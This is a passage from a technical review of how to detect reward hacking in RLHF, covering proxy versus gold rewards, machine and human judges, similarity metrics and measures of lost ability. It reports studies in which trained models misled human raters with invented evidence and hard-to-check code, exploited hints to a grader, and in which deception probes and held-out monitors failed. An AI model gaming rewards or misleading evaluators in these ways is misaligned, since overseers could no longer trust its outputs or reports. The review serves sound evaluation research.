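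The two coefficients may also correspond to two separate ways a proxy can fail. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward on average. The proxy would overestimate the gold reward, but the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mostly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

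The weakness of the design is that it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. The gold model learned from human choices, so it probably inherited some human errors. If people tend to choose confident answers over correct ones and the gold model learned to do the same, a policy that becomes more confident and less correct will get a higher gold score, and the experiment will count this as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and actual human intent the main limitation of their work. They cite an earlier case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

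They also warn that different reward models' errors may be correlated, and that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model. The second warning matters more now than in 2022 because models are much more capable. The curves are good evidence that overoptimisation has a regular shape, but the KL at which it begins will depend on the policy and reward model.

### Human and machine judges

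Most projects have no gold reward and use a judge instead. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 compared answers from successive checkpoints with those of the fine-tuned model that training started from. PPO's win rate dropped sharply late in training, which corresponds to a falling gold score.

A judge that sees two answers side by side may favour one position. If it picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always come first will have a 60% win rate against an equally good model. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. In this example, the model would win 60% of comparisons in the first pass and 40% in the second, for an average of 50%.

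Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's bias toward longer ones. Reward models often have the same bias. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites a case in which a model trained on a reward learned from StackExchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality. If the judge also prefers longer answers, the win rate will rise along with the proxy reward and appear to confirm it. If hacked answers get longer and the win rate falls anyway, the judge has marked them down despite its bias. A fall is therefore better evidence of hacking than a rise is evidence against it. Evaluators should at least report the average length of both models' answers next to the win rate.

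Researchers usually validate a machine judge by comparing its judgements with people's. Miao and colleagues did this for EPPO, their variant of PPO, which penalises a certain change in the model's last layer. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a pair of human experts each compared EPPO with two other PPO variants on general dialogue (AlpacaFarm) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). The table gives EPPO's win rate, counting ties as half.

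| Opponent and task | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty, AlpacaFarm | 65.5% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| PPO with KL penalty, TL;DR | 69.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| PPO with length penalty, AlpacaFarm | 71.0% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| PPO with length penalty, TL;DR | 62.0% | 61.5% | 60.0% |

The judges differ by at most 4 points and all favour the same method, which is reassuring if the aim is to rank methods. But averages can agree even when the judges disagree about many individual pairs, and close agreement between machine and human judges is only useful if the human judgments are right.

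### Raters who approve wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether human raters judge a model's answers correctly. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could measure the raters' mistakes as well as the model's. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. In APPS, a programming benchmark, it had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests (34 per problem on average).

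They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For QuALITY they used two reward models, one that imitated human judgements of this task and one that learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. For APPS they lacked enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They watched their raters work and found that the raters mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so in training they gave a program a point for passing the two simplest unit tests.

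Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 computing students judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

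| Task and training reward | Human approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but an evaluator who looked only at approval would have reported success each time. In the first row, each question had only two options, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and the raters did worse than that after RLHF.

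The raters' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. The QuALITY models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. The APPS model wrote programs that were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the raters' own tests while failing others. Nobody had asked for this behavior, but the training reward missed the same errors as the raters did, so the policy that exploited the reward also misled the raters.

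The result may not generalise fully, since the models were small and most people can't read a 5,000-token passage in 3 minutes. Raters with more time would have caught more errors; QuALITY's own answer key came from people who had no time limit. But Wen and colleagues point out that human ratings usually come from individuals working under time pressure, so the experiment is closer to ordinary practice than these limits suggest. It gives good reason to distrust quick human approval on tasks where errors are hard to spot, but much less reason on simple tasks such as writing a short poem.

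### Labelling individual responses

You can't tell from a win rate which responses are hacked. To identify them, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt, a response and three criteria. A response counted as hacked if it contained a lot of irrelevant material, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or kept repeating the same idea. GPT-4 could answer yes or no, or "invalid" if it was very unsure. GPT-4 was unreliable on summaries, so for those they used InfoRM, a reward model with a compressed internal representation in which hacked responses tend to be outliers.

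Two human experts then labelled 200 responses from each task, discussing disagreements until they reached consensus. Their labels matched GPT-4's on 97.5% of the dialogue responses and InfoRM's on 95% of the summaries.

These figures are high, but agreement is a weak measure when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 10 of 200 responses were hacked, and a detector flagged 5 of them and nothing else. It would agree with the experts on 195 responses, or 97.5%, while missing half the hacking. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are hacked, would be 100%, and its recall, the share of hacked responses that it flags, would be 50%. Precision and recall can't be worked out from the agreement rate alone.

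Cohen's kappa partly corrects for this. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports kappa for the language models used to detect hacking and to detect whether a model had put its hacking strategy into words. Two people each provided 120 labels. The language models agreed with them 88% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the people agreed with each other 93% of the time (kappa 0.85). An agreement of 88% and a kappa of 0.76 imply a chance agreement of about one half, so the labels were fairly evenly balanced, and 88% agreement is harder to reach by chance than it would be for a rare behaviour. This makes it arguably more informative than the 97.5%.

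The experts and GPT-4 were looking for the same listed behaviours, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 can apply the list, but not that the list is complete. A short, relevant, confidently false answer meets none of the three criteria, so they would probably have missed the misleading arguments in the QuALITY experiment.

Detectors that catch planted misbehaviour can also fail on misbehaviour that arises naturally. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger, the probe detected those programs with an AUROC of 99.3% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). It did no better than chance on the wrong answers that ordinary RLHF had produced.

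### Tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check the answer, an evaluator can compute the true reward directly. Biddulph and Carroll built such a case from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, by adding a hint pointing to a wrong answer to half of the questions. They ran separate experiments for each of six hint types, including a user's stated opinion, a black square next to one option, and a fragment of code that appeared to be the grader. The proxy reward went to the hinted answer when there was a hint and to the correct answer otherwise, while the true reward always went to the correct answer.

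The main method optimized the system prompt of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, without changing its weights. A frontier model repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that raised the proxy reward. In most of these runs, the frontier model was instructed to look for exploits. With the best prompt for each hint type, the proxy reward was between 0.86 and 0.90 and the true reward between 0.38 and 0.40. Qwen exploited the hints on 94% to 100% of the hinted questions.

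These numbers are easy to reconstruct. A model that follows every hint and gets 78% of the other questions right has a proxy reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.89 and a true reward of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39. If the same model ignored the hints and got 78% of all the questions right, its true reward would be 0.78 and its proxy reward only a little above 0.39. Because no judge is involved, there can be no dispute about whether the improvement was real. The setup is artificial, since real rewards seldom favour the wrong answer on exactly half of the prompts and real hacks aren't labelled.

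Correctness is worth checking separately even when it is part of the training reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct mathematical answer and another for brevity. The combined reward rose while correctness collapsed. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a small model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. The model trained on the sum of both rewards used 8 tokens and incorrectly answered 1.

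This happens because the brevity point is easier to earn. If a short guess earns that point every time, and a full solution is correct 90% of the time but too long to earn it, the guess has the higher expected reward, 1 against 0.9. Li and colleagues proved that in a simplified model of GRPO, training converges on the easier reward from any starting point. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B solved 22% of problems within four attempts when trained on the sum of the two rewards, and 58% when it could earn the brevity point only if its answer was correct. A developer who logged only the total reward would have missed the damage, which is a reason to log each part separately.

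Checkable tasks have two limits. First, a verifier can be too weak. In the reward for APPS, for example, passing two simple tests is an objective result but weak evidence that a program will pass the other thirty or so. Second, most of what people ask chatbots for has no answer key. A policy can keep its accuracy in maths and still become long-winded or sycophantic elsewhere, so a clean result on verified tasks applies only to those tasks.

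### What makes a check independent

A second score is useful to the extent that training hasn't already distorted it. Keeping it out of the reward isn't enough, because using it to choose a checkpoint can also distort it. Developers often save many checkpoints and release the one that a judge scores highest, which is best-of-N with checkpoints in place of responses. If twenty checkpoints are equally good and the judge's mean score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

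Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes that luck but leaves any systematic bias in place. If the judge overrates long answers, selection will favour a checkpoint that writes long answers, and the judge will overrate its answers to the new prompts too. The score in the final report should come from a check that wasn't used to train or tune the model or to choose the checkpoint.

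The check also needs to make different mistakes from the proxy. Training might raise the proxy by 2 points, of which 0.5 comes from better answers and 1.5 from longer ones. A check that rewards length half as much as the proxy does would rise by 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so most of the gain would seem real when only a quarter of it was. A check that ignored length would rise by 0.5. A larger reward model from the same family, or a judge that learned from similar preferences, can share the proxy's errors in this way. Verified answers and similarity to a reference answer have different weaknesses from learned preferences.

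An evaluator can sometimes remove a shared weakness by hiding part of the response. In another of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, a model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticise its own solution. The training grader read the whole response, so admitting a flaw could lower the model's reward, and the researchers expected the model to learn to stop admitting flaws. For the true reward, one grader saw only the chain, and another checked whether the self-criticism was genuine.

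A check can become less accurate even when the model isn't trained against it. In preliminary experiments, the LessWrong post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training a model against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less accurate, and that training against the probe sometimes made the monitor less accurate. The post recommends having some evidence or theoretical reason to believe that a held-out check will stay accurate after the training in question. The most direct evidence comes from validating the check again on the trained policy's own answers, because agreement measured on the reference model's answers can be badly out of date. In the first QuALITY experiment, for example, raters misjudged 43% of the answers from before RLHF and 59% of those from after it.

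## Similarity to reference answers as an independent check

For some prompts, an evaluator has a good answer that a person wrote or verified. Comparing a policy's responses with these *reference answers* gives a second score. The evaluator keeps the prompts and reference answers out of training. Each checkpoint then responds to the prompts, and the evaluator plots the responses' mean similarity to the reference answers beside the mean proxy reward. If the reward keeps rising after similarity starts to fall, the policy may be hacking the reward.

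Similarity to good reference answers, which bears on quality, is easy to confuse with similarity to the reference model's own answers, which measures drift, much as KL does. In the four-response example, the chance that a response from the policy matches one from the reference model is 0.38 if the policy is still the reference model, 0.31 at λ = 2, 0.23 at λ = 1 and 0.07 at λ = 0.5. The chance is already lower at λ = 2, even though quality rises there.

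Reference answers can come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate answers like them, and later training may lower similarity simply by moving the model away from that style.

### How the metrics compare two texts

The older metrics count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-N has three versions: precision (P) is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer, recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's n-grams that also occur in the response, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between.

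Suppose the reference answer is "the bridge closed on Monday for repairs" and the response is "officials closed the bridge on Monday for repairs". The longest common subsequence is "the bridge on Monday for repairs", which has 6 words. The response has 8 words and the reference answer has 7, so precision is 6/8, recall is 6/7, and F1 is 2 × 6/(8 + 7) = 0.80.

BLEU, the traditional metric in machine translation, uses only precision. It takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n-grams of one to four words and multiplies it by e^(1 − r/c) if the response's length c is less than the reference answer's length r. Without that factor, a policy could get a high score by producing only a few words that were very likely to be in the reference answer.

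METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and words with the same stem. Its original form combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 10PR/(R + 9P), which gives recall most of the weight. It then reduces the score by up to half for scrambled word order. The reduction is a fraction equal to 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³, where a chunk is an unbroken run of matched words.

The table applies these metrics to three responses. Two are true, and one has the wrong day.

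| Response | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| officials closed the bridge on Monday for repairs | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| the bridge closed on Tuesday for repairs | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| repair work shut the crossing on Monday | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.53 |

ROUGE-L and BLEU score the false sentence highest. METEOR scores the first sentence above the false one and gives the third some credit for "repair" and "shut", but all four metrics score the third far below the false one.

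Newer metrics compare meanings, or try to. BERTScore uses a language model to turn every token into a vector that depends on its context. For each token in the reference answer, it finds the most similar token in the response, and it averages these similarities to get recall:

R = (1/|a|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, yⱼ).

Here aᵢ and yⱼ are the token vectors of the reference answer and the response, and |a| is the number of tokens in the reference answer. Precision matches each response token to its most similar reference token and averages over the response, and F1 combines precision and recall as before. Raw BERTScores of ordinary English text fall in a narrow, high range, so some papers rescale them against the typical score of unrelated sentences. A raw 0.80 therefore can't be compared with a rescaled 0.42.

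Embedding similarity represents each whole text as one vector and scores a pair of texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). It handles paraphrase well, but a single vector can easily lose details such as a date or a "not". BLEURT is a language model trained first to predict scores such as BLEU and BERTScore, then tuned on human ratings of translations. It can therefore recognise a good paraphrase, but it may share the errors of a reward model trained on similar ratings.

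### A reliable metric, a false alarm and a miss

The four-response example shows how much the results depend on the metric. Suppose a metric gives A, B, C and D similarities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The "Reliable" column below shows the mean for each policy. The next column shows the means if C is a good answer worded differently from the reference answer and so scores only 0.3. The last column shows the means if, instead, D copies the reference answer's wording but gets the crucial fact wrong, like the sentence about Tuesday, and scores 0.8.

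| Policy | Mean proxy reward | Mean quality | Reliable | C in other words | D close in wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| λ = 2 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| λ = 1 | 1.78 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| λ = 0.5 | 3.31 | −0.85 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The reliable metric rises and falls with quality. If C is worded differently from the reference, similarity falls from the start, so an evaluator would suspect hacking at λ = 2, when the answers had improved. Similarity correctly reflects the collapse at λ = 0.5, but it can't show where the improvement ended. If D is worded much like the reference, similarity rises along with the proxy reward, and the evaluator would miss the hacking.

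Even the reliable metric changes very little around the peak. The difference between λ = 2 and λ = 1 is 0.017, while the scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If every prompt were like this one and each policy answered each prompt once, an evaluator would need roughly 1,000 prompts for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A few dozen prompts would be enough to detect the fall to 0.27.

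### Translation rewards and a held-out metric

Machine translation is a good test of the procedure because reference translations are plentiful. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained translation models on a learned reward that scored each translation without using a reference. In every round, the model produced eight candidates for each source sentence and trained on the one with the highest reward. BLEURT, which does use reference translations, was not part of the reward.

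One experiment used COMET-QE-DA as the reward model for two translation models on two groups of languages. In three of the four combinations, BLEURT fell as the reward rose, from the beginning in the worst case and after an initial rise in the other two. In those two, an evaluator could have stopped training at a fairly good checkpoint.

The reward model's errors were obvious. In one example, the task was to translate a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky into English. A correct translation scored 2.84, while the same heading followed by five invented tips on responsible drinking scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58. Such errors were rare early in training but became more common once the model being trained began to learn from the mistaken scores.

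These test results are for NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model from Meta, on English, Ukrainian and Czech. COMET, another metric that uses reference translations, comes from the same family as the reward model.

| Direction | BLEURT before and after | COMET before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 → 72.5 | 83.1 → 85.2 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 → 33.2 | 71.1 → 64.7 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 → 29.7 | 73.2 → 70.5 |
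| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 → 30.1 | 57.3 → 73.8 |
| Average | 59.4 → 41.4 | 71.2 → 73.6 |

He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found many translations in the wrong language. The fall in BLEURT therefore reflected real damage, which an evaluator relying on average COMET would have missed. COMET was not an independent check even though it compares outputs with a reference translation. The averages also hide a real improvement from English to Ukrainian, which is a reason to report similarity separately for each type of prompt.

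BLEURT isn't fully independent of the reward either. He et al. point out that most of the strong open metrics and reward models for translation were trained on human ratings collected for the same annual competition, WMT. A plain overlap metric doesn't have that problem. It would give the German heading a score near zero, for example. If the correct heading were the reference answer, the version with the five tips would have a ROUGE-1 recall of 1, since it contains every word of the heading, but a precision of about 7/28, for an F1 of 0.4.

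### Lower overlap without worse answers

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) used BLEURT as the reward and kept BLEU out of training. In Japanese-to-English translation, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 while BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, which looks like a typical case of reward hacking.

The human ratings don't support that reading. Crowd workers compared the new translations with the original model's on how much of the meaning was right, how much was covered, and how fluent the text was. Counting ties as half a win, the BLEURT-trained model won 49% of the Japanese comparisons on meaning, 51% on coverage and 51% on fluency. Pooled over three language pairs, it was slightly ahead on meaning and coverage and level on fluency. With about 50 comparisons per language pair, the Japanese figures have standard errors of around 5 points,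 so a small gain or loss is possible, but not a collapse to match the fall in BLEU.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and a smoothed version of BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They did the judging themselves, but the result is consistent with how BLEU works, because BLEU gives no credit for near-synonyms. In many of the improved translations, the model had chosen words closer in meaning to the reference, such as "the latest" instead of "modern" where the reference said "recent".

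In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of Generated Text*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) found a similar decline in a chatbot setting. They trained Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, to answer StackExchange questions and compared its answers with those of the site's users.

| Metric | Base model | After fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.194 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
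| ROUGE-2 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.064 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.149 | 0.139 | 0.132 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.791 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.803 |

Every score was lower after PPO than after fine-tuning. This could be reward hacking, but longer responses could explain much of the drop. Xu and Zubiaga found that PPO made outputs longer on a different task, following general instructions. Suppose a 50-word response shares 20 words with a 50-word reference answer, for an F1 of 0.40. If the response grows to 100 words without losing or adding a match, F1 drops to 0.27 while recall stays at 0.40. Whether the longer response is worse depends on the content of the 50 added words. When a user asked what soil suits a cactus, the PPO model repeated the fine-tuned model's answer almost word for word and added advice on watering and sunlight.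 Some readers would find that advice useful, and others would consider it padding.

Added words can't be the whole explanation, because BERTScore recall also fell, though only half as much as precision. A change of style might account for the rest. The fine-tuned model had just learned to imitate StackExchange answers, so it had an advantage when the reference answers came from the same site. The untuned base model also had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, which is evidence against using ROUGE to measure answer quality.

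On the instruction task, the win rate assigned by a machine judge rose from 9% after fine-tuning to 21% after PPO, but this result comes from separately trained models and a judge that may favour longer answers. We can't infer from it what happened on StackExchange. An evaluator would need reward scores and some human comparisons for the same StackExchange answers to distinguish reward hacking from a change of style. The similarity figures show little more than that the answers moved away from the users' wording.

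### When the meaning survives and the score falls

The StackExchange experiment does not directly measure how much useful content each answer kept. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) includes such a measure for a different task, in which a model reconstructs a short text from another language model's internal activations. The original text is therefore an exact reference. Another model, Qwen3-32B, used only the reconstruction to answer one question about the gist and one about a detail, then graded its answers against the original.

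They trained the reconstructing model with DPO on preference pairs chosen using different rewards. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and BERTScore is in its rescaled form.

| Reward used to choose the pairs | BERTScore F1 | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |

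Training on gist raised both content scores but lowered BERTScore. Training on BERTScore had almost no effect, even on BERTScore itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that BERTScore alone does not reliably show whether a reconstruction preserved the information.

This conclusion is limited because the same judge, Qwen3-32B, supplied both the rewards and the final scores for gist and detail, so part of the improvement could come from hacking the judge. The share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.8% to 3.1% under the gist reward, and BERTScore may have correctly reflected this increase.

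A further experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, which had no part in the training, to judge a related model trained with four rounds of DPO on a mixed reward. The model's score for recovering the intent of a harmful request rose from 0.64 to 0.77, so some of the gain in gist carried over to a new judge. But on summaries of patient notes, it recovered the patient's age to within two years in only 27% of cases, down from 49%, and the patient's sex in 70%, down from 96%. Training had improved the reconstruction of general meaning but damaged the recovery of some specific facts, and a single similarity score cannot represent both changes.

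### Similarity as the training reward

Researchers used overlap metrics as rewards for years before RLHF, and their results show fairly clearly how such metrics fail. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to maximise ROUGE on news summaries. It had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L of the models compared, but human readers rated it lowest for readability. Its summaries often ended in short, truncated sentences. Combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary next-word training solved the problem, and the combined model was rated highest for both readability and relevance. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the same kind of mixture to keep its summaries readable.

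Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, reviews this history and finds that metrics based on meaning led to much less hacking than metrics based on shared words. Shu and colleagues' results with BLEURT as a reward fit that account. Some hacking still occurred, however, and a recent case shows how quickly a sensible similarity score can fail once a policy trains on it.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, critique them and choose the better one. A model can choose correctly for bad reasons, so the training also rewarded critiques that resembled those of human annotators. An outside language model picked out the points in each critique and counted the matches.

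Before training, they tested several versions of the score on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or unsound. The most accurate version, recall (the share of the human's points that the model also made), agreed with 46 of the labels. But during training, the model learned to write a very large number of critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

For example, if a human made 3 points and the model makes 4, of which 2 match, recall is 0.67. If the model makes 20 points that include all 3, recall rises to 1, although the other 17 are irrelevant or wrong. F1 would fall from 0.57 to 0.26 because precision drops to 0.15. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to F1, but in long runs the model started to repeat identical critiques. Repetition could have raised precision if the scoring model counted each copy as a new match. The similarity reward went up again while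 the share of correct choices declined, and the researchers had to tell the scoring model to check for repeated arguments.

The test on 49 critiques used the output of models that had not been rewarded for padding their answers, so its result no longer applied once training had changed the critiques. More generally, Gehrmann recommends that developers of metrics and developers of reward models share methods, but that neither metrics nor reward models replace the other.

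### Validating the metric

Like other held-out checks, the metric should be validated on the trained policy's own responses, in this case by correlating its scores with careful human judgements. The sample should also include responses from earlier checkpoints, because the metric has to detect changes between checkpoints.

Gehrmann distinguishes two levels at which a metric can agree with people. It agrees at the segment level if it ranks individual responses as people do, and at the system level if its average scores rank whole models as people do. Plotting checkpoints requires system-level agreement, while finding the hacked responses in a batch requires segment-level agreement. A metric can do well at one level and badly at the other.

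A metric's high published correlation with human ratings may not hold when the metric is used to compare checkpoints. Shu and colleagues cite an analysis of a 2019 translation competition in which almost every metric's correlation with human ratings dropped to zero or below when the comparison covered only the few best systems. Metrics can easily distinguish a good system from a terrible one, but neighbouring checkpoints are usually much closer in quality.

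Length needs a separate check because it can produce a correlation by itself. Let r_sq be the correlation between similarity and human-rated quality, r_sl between similarity and length, and r_ql between quality and length. The correlation that remains after allowing for a linear effect of length is

(r_sq − r_sl · r_ql) / √[(1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_ql²)].

If the three correlations are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.14, so most of the metric's apparent agreement with people came from length. Comparing responses of similar length is a simpler alternative if there are enough of them. For ROUGE and BERTScore, reporting precision and recall separately also helps, as the StackExchange results show.

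Using several reference answers per prompt reduces false alarms. The usual method is to score a response against each one and keep the highest score. In the bridge example, adding the reference answer "repair work closed the crossing on Monday" would raise the ROUGE-L of the third response from 0.43 to 0.86. This highest score tends to rise as references are added, so every checkpoint should be scored against the same set. The added answers should differ in wording, length and approach, because a good answer that takes a different approach would still score low against five versions of the same sentence.

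Finally, the evaluator should pair responses known to be hacked with good responses to the same prompts and calculate how often the metric scores the good one higher. This share is best calculated separately for padding, repetition, the wrong language and false statements in familiar wording, since a metric may catch one and miss another. ROUGE-L F1 would catch the German whisky heading and the list of tips, but it scores the sentence with the wrong day above both true ones. Zhao and colleagues also used a simple score that could catch such errors, the F1 of the proper nouns and numbers that two texts share. In the bridge example, it gives 1 to both true sentences and 0 to the false one.

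## Measuring the abilities a model keeps

An evaluator measures retained ability by running the reference model and the trained policy on the same benchmarks and comparing the scores. The benchmarks should include skills that alignment training didn't target. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define forgetting as the average drop over K benchmarks:

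F = (1/K) Σₖ [cₖ(π_ref) − cₖ(π)],

where cₖ is the score on benchmark k. A positive F is an alignment tax.

Everything except the weights should stay the same, including the prompts, the decoding settings, the length limit and the program that extracts the answers. Pretrained models are an exception, because they may not answer in the form a benchmark expects. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave them a few worked examples solely to show the answer format. Without those examples, the comparison would partly measure how well each model follows the format. Pretrained models also sometimes continue past the answer and start another question, so the researchers set stop sequences, which end the output after the answer.

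### Which model to compare against

Suppose a model solves 50% of a maths benchmark after pretraining, 62% after supervised fine-tuning and 58% after RLHF. The final score is 8 points higher than the pretrained model's but 4 points lower than the fine-tuned model's. An evaluator judging the RLHF method needs the fine-tuned model as the baseline, because comparing with the pretrained model would attribute the gains from fine-tuning to RLHF.

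Gains over a pretrained model also need careful interpretation. Harmon and colleagues found large improvements in maths after instruction tuning, but they think much of this is better access to knowledge the model already had, since pretrained models often need carefully built prompts to use that knowledge. A weak prompt for the pretrained model lowers its baseline score, which can hide a loss of ability after training.

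The baseline may also be a model that has already been aligned. Kim and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained on preferences before releasing it. Their F therefore measures the ability lost in one more round of preference training and leaves out any loss from earlier rounds.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with these results:

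| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong before training | 100 | 200 |

Accuracy is 70% both times. When a model gains G questions and loses L out of N, its accuracy changes by 100(G − L)/N percentage points, which is zero here. Yet the model lost 100 correct answers. Harmon and colleagues measure forgetting as a share of all the questions, which gives 10%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses the share of questions the model used to get right, which gives 14%. Evaluators can't calculate either figure from the two averages, so they need to keep the result for every question. Harmon and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that facts don't substitute for one another, so learning one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

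Some of the 100 losses may only be lucky guesses that failed the second time. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. With four options, three-quarters of guesses are wrong, so if 30% of answers are wrong, the model must be guessing on 40% of the questions and getting 10% right by luck. They estimate the losses due to chance as the lucky share times the share wrong afterwards, 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, and subtract this from the raw 10% to get 7%. (Their own worked example, a fall from 80% to 70%, gives "about 6%" where the formula gives 8%.)

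This correction is probably too small. It assumes that questions the model guessed correctly are no more likely than others to go wrong the second time. But if the model still doesn't know the answer, it will guess again and be wrong three times out of four. A model whose knowledge hadn't changed would then lose 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% of the questions and gain as many, so most of the losses in the table could be luck. Evaluators can measure losses from chance more directly by running the reference model twice with different random seeds and counting the losses between runs. If decoding is deterministic, they can shuffle the answer options instead.

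Losses can also come and go during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tracked models through supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and found that for up to 25% of a benchmark's questions, an earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the final model did not. Lucky guesses inflate this kind of count too. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question at eight successive checkpoints has a 65% chance of being right at least once and wrong at the last checkpoint.

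### Abilities and indicators of change

| Measure | Typical test | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, school maths problems in words | Ability |
| Knowledge | MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | Ability |
| Coding | HumanEval, short programs that must pass unit tests | Ability |
| Instruction following | IFEval, requests a program can check, such as a word limit | Ability |
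| Perplexity | Probability the model gives to held-out text | Indicator |
| Output diversity | Differences among several responses to one prompt | Indicator |

A lower score on an ability test means the model did the task worse, at least under the test's conditions, while a change in perplexity or diversity means only that its behaviour has changed.

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. If that average rises from 2.0 to 2.2 nats, perplexity rises from 7.4 to 9.0. An aligned model has learned to answer people instead of continuing web pages, so its perplexity on web pages may well go up while its knowledge stays the same. Perplexity can also barely change when a model gets much worse at a skill. If 1% of the tokens are mathematical and their average negative log-probability rises by one nat, the overall average rises by 0.01 nats and perplexity by 1%.

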